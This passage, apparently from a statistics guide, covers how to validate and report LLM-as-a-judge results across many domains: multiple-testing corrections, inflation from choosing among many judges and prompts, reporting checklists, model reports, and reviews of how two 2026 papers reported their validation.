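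Ordinary survey sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the researcher picks 30 of the 300 domains at random and the judge passes in 24. With 95% confidence, the judge would pass the same test in at least about 64% of all 300. This takes 9,000 labels instead of 90,000. There is no basis for the 64% if the researcher instead picks domains because they seem typical or because annotators are easy to find for them.

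Errors in the test also affect the estimate. A judge that is good enough in all 300 domains, but has only an 80% chance of passing in each, would pass in 24 of 30 on average. The 64% is a lower bound on the share of domains where the judge would pass, which can be well below the share where it is good enough. False passes raise the estimate. With a limited budget, it may therefore be better to test fewer domains with enough items in each.

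A sample provides much less information about any particular domain that the researcher did not test. The FDR guarantee covers only tested hypotheses, so it can't certify the judge in the other 270 domains. The researcher can say only that the judge would probably pass in one of them chosen at random. Users rarely choose their domain at random, however, and someone who wants to label irony already has reason to expect worse than average performance. Sampling separately within groups of similar domains would give more relevant estimates, but each group would need its own sample of reasonable size. If a mistake in one domain would have serious consequences, the researcher still has to collect labels there.

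## How to report the number of domains where the judge passes

A researcher who has tested a judge in the five domains of the example table could report that it passes in two, three or four of them, depending on the correction.

| Correction | Domains passed | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (A, B, C, D) | In four domains, at least two of the three p-values were below 0.05. |
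| BH on all 15 comparisons | 4 (A, B, C, D) | On average, at most 5% of the judge's wins are false, if the comparisons are independent or positively dependent. |
| BY on all 15 comparisons | 2 (A, B) | On average, at most 5% of the judge's wins are false, whatever the dependence. |
| BH or BY inside each domain | 3 (A, B, C) | On average, at most 5% of the wins in any one domain are false. |
| BH on the domain p-values | 3 (A, B, C) | On average, at most 5% of the passes are false, if the domains are independent or positively dependent. |
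| Holm on the domain p-values | 2 (A, B) | With 95% confidence, the judge deserves both passes. |
| Confidence bound | At least 2, or at least 3 if the domains are independent | With 95% confidence, the judge deserves to pass in at least that many of the five domains. |

The same count can support different claims. The judge passes in domains A and B under both pooled BY and Holm, so a reader who sees only "2 of 5" can't tell which claim the researcher is making.

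### What to report with the count

Calderon and colleagues list what to report with the alt-test, but they wrote the list for a test in a single domain. A count over several domains needs more explanation, so the table adds items that follow from the problems with families, passes and selective reporting described in earlier sections. It also shows which items are from the original list.

| What to report | Why readers need it | On the list of Calderon and colleagues? |
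|---|---|---|
| Every domain tested, including failures | The researcher could otherwise report only the successes | No, but their model sentence gives the total |
| Which domains passed | Most readers will use the judge in only one or two of them | No |
| The family of p-values | Adding or dropping a domain can change the verdict on another | No |
| The correction and its target q | BH and BY can give different counts | No |
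| The pass rule | A pass could mean beating half of the annotators or all of them | Only the winning rate |
| The margin and the reason for it | A wider margin produces more passes | Yes |
| The number of items and annotators in each domain, and who the annotators were | A good judge often fails when there are few items | Yes |
| Agreement among the annotators in each domain | Unreliable annotators are easy to beat | Yes |
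| ρ in each domain, with an interval | A near miss and a clear failure both count as failures | ρ without the interval |
| Every judge and prompt tried, and how the researcher chose among them | More attempts produce more lucky passes | Only the judges compared |

A researcher should also name any domain where people will use the judge without having tested it there. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that treats each language as a domain. The checklist covers whether researchers validated the judge in every language, stated which languages they left out, and gave a confidence estimate for each language.

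The total number of domains may also need explaining. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* reports results for 103 grading criteria, but its rubrics originally had 115. It leaves out 20, some of which would have required giving the models web access, and adds eight overall scores, one for each task. Each overall score is an average of other criteria, so the 103 results are not 103 separate pieces of evidence. Readers can work this out because the paper accounts for every criterion.

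One sentence is usually enough to describe the family of tests. For example, Abeliuk and colleagues disclosed that they had made no joint correction across domains, so readers know to be sceptical of a single domain that stands out.

Agreement among annotators can vary widely within one study. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, the human graders on the task about nudging people to save energy had an agreement of 0.68 on whether a student had made a serious attempt, but only 0.035 on whether the answer reached a clear conclusion. Agreement of 0.035 is barely above chance, so a pass on that criterion would be weak evidence of the judge's quality. For this reason, Omar and colleagues recommend always reporting human agreement next to the verdict.

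Their results also show why a verdict should be reported with its estimate. With the default prompts, four pairings of judge and dataset failed because the estimates were too uncertain, even though the judge's labels maintained or raised the panel's agreement. Another 12 passed although the judge lowered the agreement slightly. Someone who saw only the verdicts might conclude that the judges in the second group were better.

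### Choosing among judges and prompts

Researchers often try several models and prompts and report the one that does best. Each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, and a correction that covers only the chosen judge's p-values doesn't account for the other attempts.

Omar and colleagues found 71 passes among 201 pairings using the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. The number rose to 95 when they counted a pairing as a pass if the judge's best prompting technique for that pairing passed. The best single technique, an ensemble that takes a majority vote over three prompts, passed 83 times. Gemini-3.5 Flash-Lite passed on 11 of 20 datasets with its best single technique, but on 14 when the technique could vary by dataset.

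Some of the additional passes are probably real, because a better prompt can make a better judge, but trying four techniques also leaves much more room for false passes. A judge exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing with one technique and an 18.5% chance of passing at least once with four independent ones. If every judge that should have failed were exactly at the margin, about 24 of the 95 passes would be false, compared with about seven of the 71 with one technique. The actual number is probably much lower, because most bad judges are well beyond the margin and the techniques are not independent (the ensemble, for instance, is a vote among three of the others).

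The inflation comes from choosing and testing a judge on the same items. Suppose six judges each trail an annotator by exactly the margin of 0.2, and the researcher tests them on 100 items. With a standard deviation of 0.6, each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.06. If the errors are independent, the best-looking judge will appear to trail by only about 0.12 on average, because the researcher has picked the judge whose error was most favourable. The chance that at least one of the six gets a p-value below 0.05 is 26%. If the researcher then tests the chosen judge on new items, the chance of a false win is 5% again, because the errors on those items don't depend on the earlier choice.

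Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to compare judges by ρ and report the winning rate of the judge they select. If both figures come from the same items, the winning rate will tend to be too high.

The number of attempts can also differ between domains. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, most criteria had about 50 combinations of model and prompt, but the coherence of answers about nudging had 167 because the researchers studied that task in more depth. Suppose each combination had a 0.7% chance of a false pass, the figure for a judge unacceptable against three independent annotators without correction. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 30% for 50 combinations and 70% for 167. Combinations tested on the same answers tend to pass or fail together, so the real chances are lower, but the criterion with more attempts is still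 more likely to have a false pass.

Automatic prompt optimisers add attempts that are easy to overlook, because a list of the final prompts would not include the rejected ones. One of the optimisers in that study produced five new prompts in each of five rounds and ranked them by how many criteria they predicted correctly.

The simplest remedy is to set aside some of the labelled items, try any number of judges and prompts on them, and then test only the best combination on the rest. Any item used as a worked example in the prompt must also stay out of the test. The correction then needs to cover only the comparisons for that combination, 15 in the example table.

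The alternative is to include every attempt in the family. Suppose the judge in the example table was the best of six attempts, and the other five had no p-values below 0.05. The family then has 90 p-values instead of 15. Pooled BH passes the judge in only one domain (A) instead of four, and pooled BY doesn't pass it in any.

When there are many candidate judges, choosing one on some items and testing it on others is usually a better use of labels than correcting for every judge tried. At a margin of 0.15, one uncorrected comparison requires 99 items (section 7). Testing six judges on the same items with a Bonferroni correction raises that to 168, which is enough to choose a judge on 69 items and test it on the other 99. With 50 candidates, Bonferroni requires about 248 items, which would leave about 149 for choosing. Correcting for every judge makes more sense when the researcher wants a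 verdict on each one, as in a study that compares models.

A researcher can also commit to one prompting technique before seeing any results. Someone who had chosen the ensemble in advance could report 83 passes without correcting for the other techniques.

### Two model reports

The two reports below describe the example table. For both, I assume that each annotator is an expert who labelled 100 items and that the standard deviation is 0.6, which gives the approximate values of ρ. The agreement figures, like the p-values, are invented.

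| Domain | Agreement among experts | Wins under pooled BY | Domain p-value | ρ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 3 of 3 | 0.0012 | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.88) |
| B | 0.58 | 2 of 3 | 0.006 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.86) |
| C | 0.66 | 1 of 3 | 0.018 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.85) |
| D | 0.51 | 0 of 3 | 0.07 | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.83) |
| E | 0.60 | 0 of 3 | 0.6 | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.80) |

The first report uses pooled BY:

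> The judge passed the alt-test in two of the five domains (A and B) and failed in C, D and E. We chose the domains before collecting any labels, and chose the model and prompt on separate items. Three experts labelled 100 items in each domain. We set the margin at 0.2 because expert labels are expensive and we can tolerate occasional errors. We applied the BY correction to all 15 comparisons at once, with q = 0.05. The judge passed a domain if it beat at least two of the three experts. The correction limits the expected share of false wins to 5%, but does not limit the share of false passes. The failures do not show that the judge is unacceptable in C, D or E. The table gives the agreement among experts and the judge's ρ in each domain.

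The second uses a confidence bound:

> With 95% confidence, the judge deserves to pass in at least two of the five domains we tested, namely A and B. It deserves to pass in a domain if it is less than 0.2 worse than at least two of the three experts there. We chose this margin because expert labels are expensive and we can tolerate occasional errors. Each expert labelled 100 items, and we chose the domains, model and prompt without using these items. We computed one p-value per domain and used the Bonferroni bound and Holm's procedure, which are valid under any dependence between domains. The judge may also deserve to pass in C, D or E, but our data do not establish this. The table gives the agreement among experts and the judge's ρ in each domain.

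If the domains were independent and the researcher had planned to use closed testing with Fisher's method, the researcher could write in the first sentence that the judge deserves to pass in at least three domains: A, B and at least one of C and D.

The table also keeps readers from overinterpreting the difference between a pass and a fail. Under pooled BY, the judge passes in B and fails in C, although its ρ is nearly the same in both (0.80 and 0.79).

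A paper might condense all of this into a sentence such as "The judge is valid in 80% of domains." The 80% is four out of five, which could come from pooled BH or from no correction at all. "Valid" suggests that the judge is as good as an expert, when it may be worse by almost the whole margin. And "of domains" suggests a claim about domains in general. Even if the researcher had drawn the five at random from a large collection, four passes would show with 95% confidence only that the judge would pass the same test in at least 34% of the collection. A better version is:

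> The judge passed in four (A, B, C and D) of the five domains we tested. We applied BH to all 15 comparisons at q = 0.05. A pass means we found the judge to be less than 0.2 worse than at least two of the three experts.

### How two 2026 papers report their validation

*BenGER*, the German legal reasoning benchmark, reports most of the items in the list. It states the margin, the correction, q and the pass rule, and it gives the winning rates of judges that failed. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Opus-4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers and passed, while the other four judges failed. The paper applies BY separately to each judge's five comparisons, not to all 30 comparisons together.

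The researchers also acknowledge that this evidence is weak, and describe the two passes as a promising direction, not an established result. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions in the test, and the 95% interval for the main judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

They considered giving separate verdicts for civil, public and criminal law, as Calderon and colleagues recommend, but each reviewer would then have had only three to seven solutions per area. With three solutions, the smallest possible p-value from the Wilcoxon test is 1/8, so even a perfect judge could not win. Explaining why they combined the areas was better than reporting an uninformative "0 of 3 areas."

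Splitting the solutions into human-written and model-written domains mattered more. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0.60 on human-written solutions but zero on model-written ones, and the other judges' winning rates fell too. Small samples may explain part of this, but the main judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. Since the benchmark uses the judge mainly to score language models, a reader who saw only the pass on human-written solutions would overestimate how well the researchers had validated it.

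Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, validated a judge by domain without p-values. They asked language models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to score the responses on five measures, such as whether the code estimated the right quantity. One of the two researchers scored a sample by hand. The judge had to reach a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.8 against these scores, and it did in all 20 combinations they tested.

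The table in their appendix shows that they tested the judge on responses from Anthropic's models in all three domains, but on responses from OpenAI's models only in child welfare. With five measures, that makes 20 of 30 possible combinations, so "20 of 20" leaves out the ten they didn't test. Some of the 20 were also close to the threshold. For one measure in healthcare, the judge agreed with the researcher on 49 of 54 responses, which gives a kappa of 0.815 with a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.97. The judge would have failed on this measure if the whole interval had to be above 0.8.

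When Zhang and Coston added newer models, they checked the judge again on 105 responses from all three domains combined. Kappa fell below the original threshold of 0.8 on three of the five measures. On whether a response described its own code accurately, the judge agreed with the researcher on 102 responses, but kappa was zero because the judge had called every description accurate, including the three that the researcher considered inaccurate. Zhang and Coston kept the judge after also looking at the raw agreement, the label frequencies and the kinds of disagreement. They report all of these figures, so readers can decide whether the lower kappas matter for their own use.
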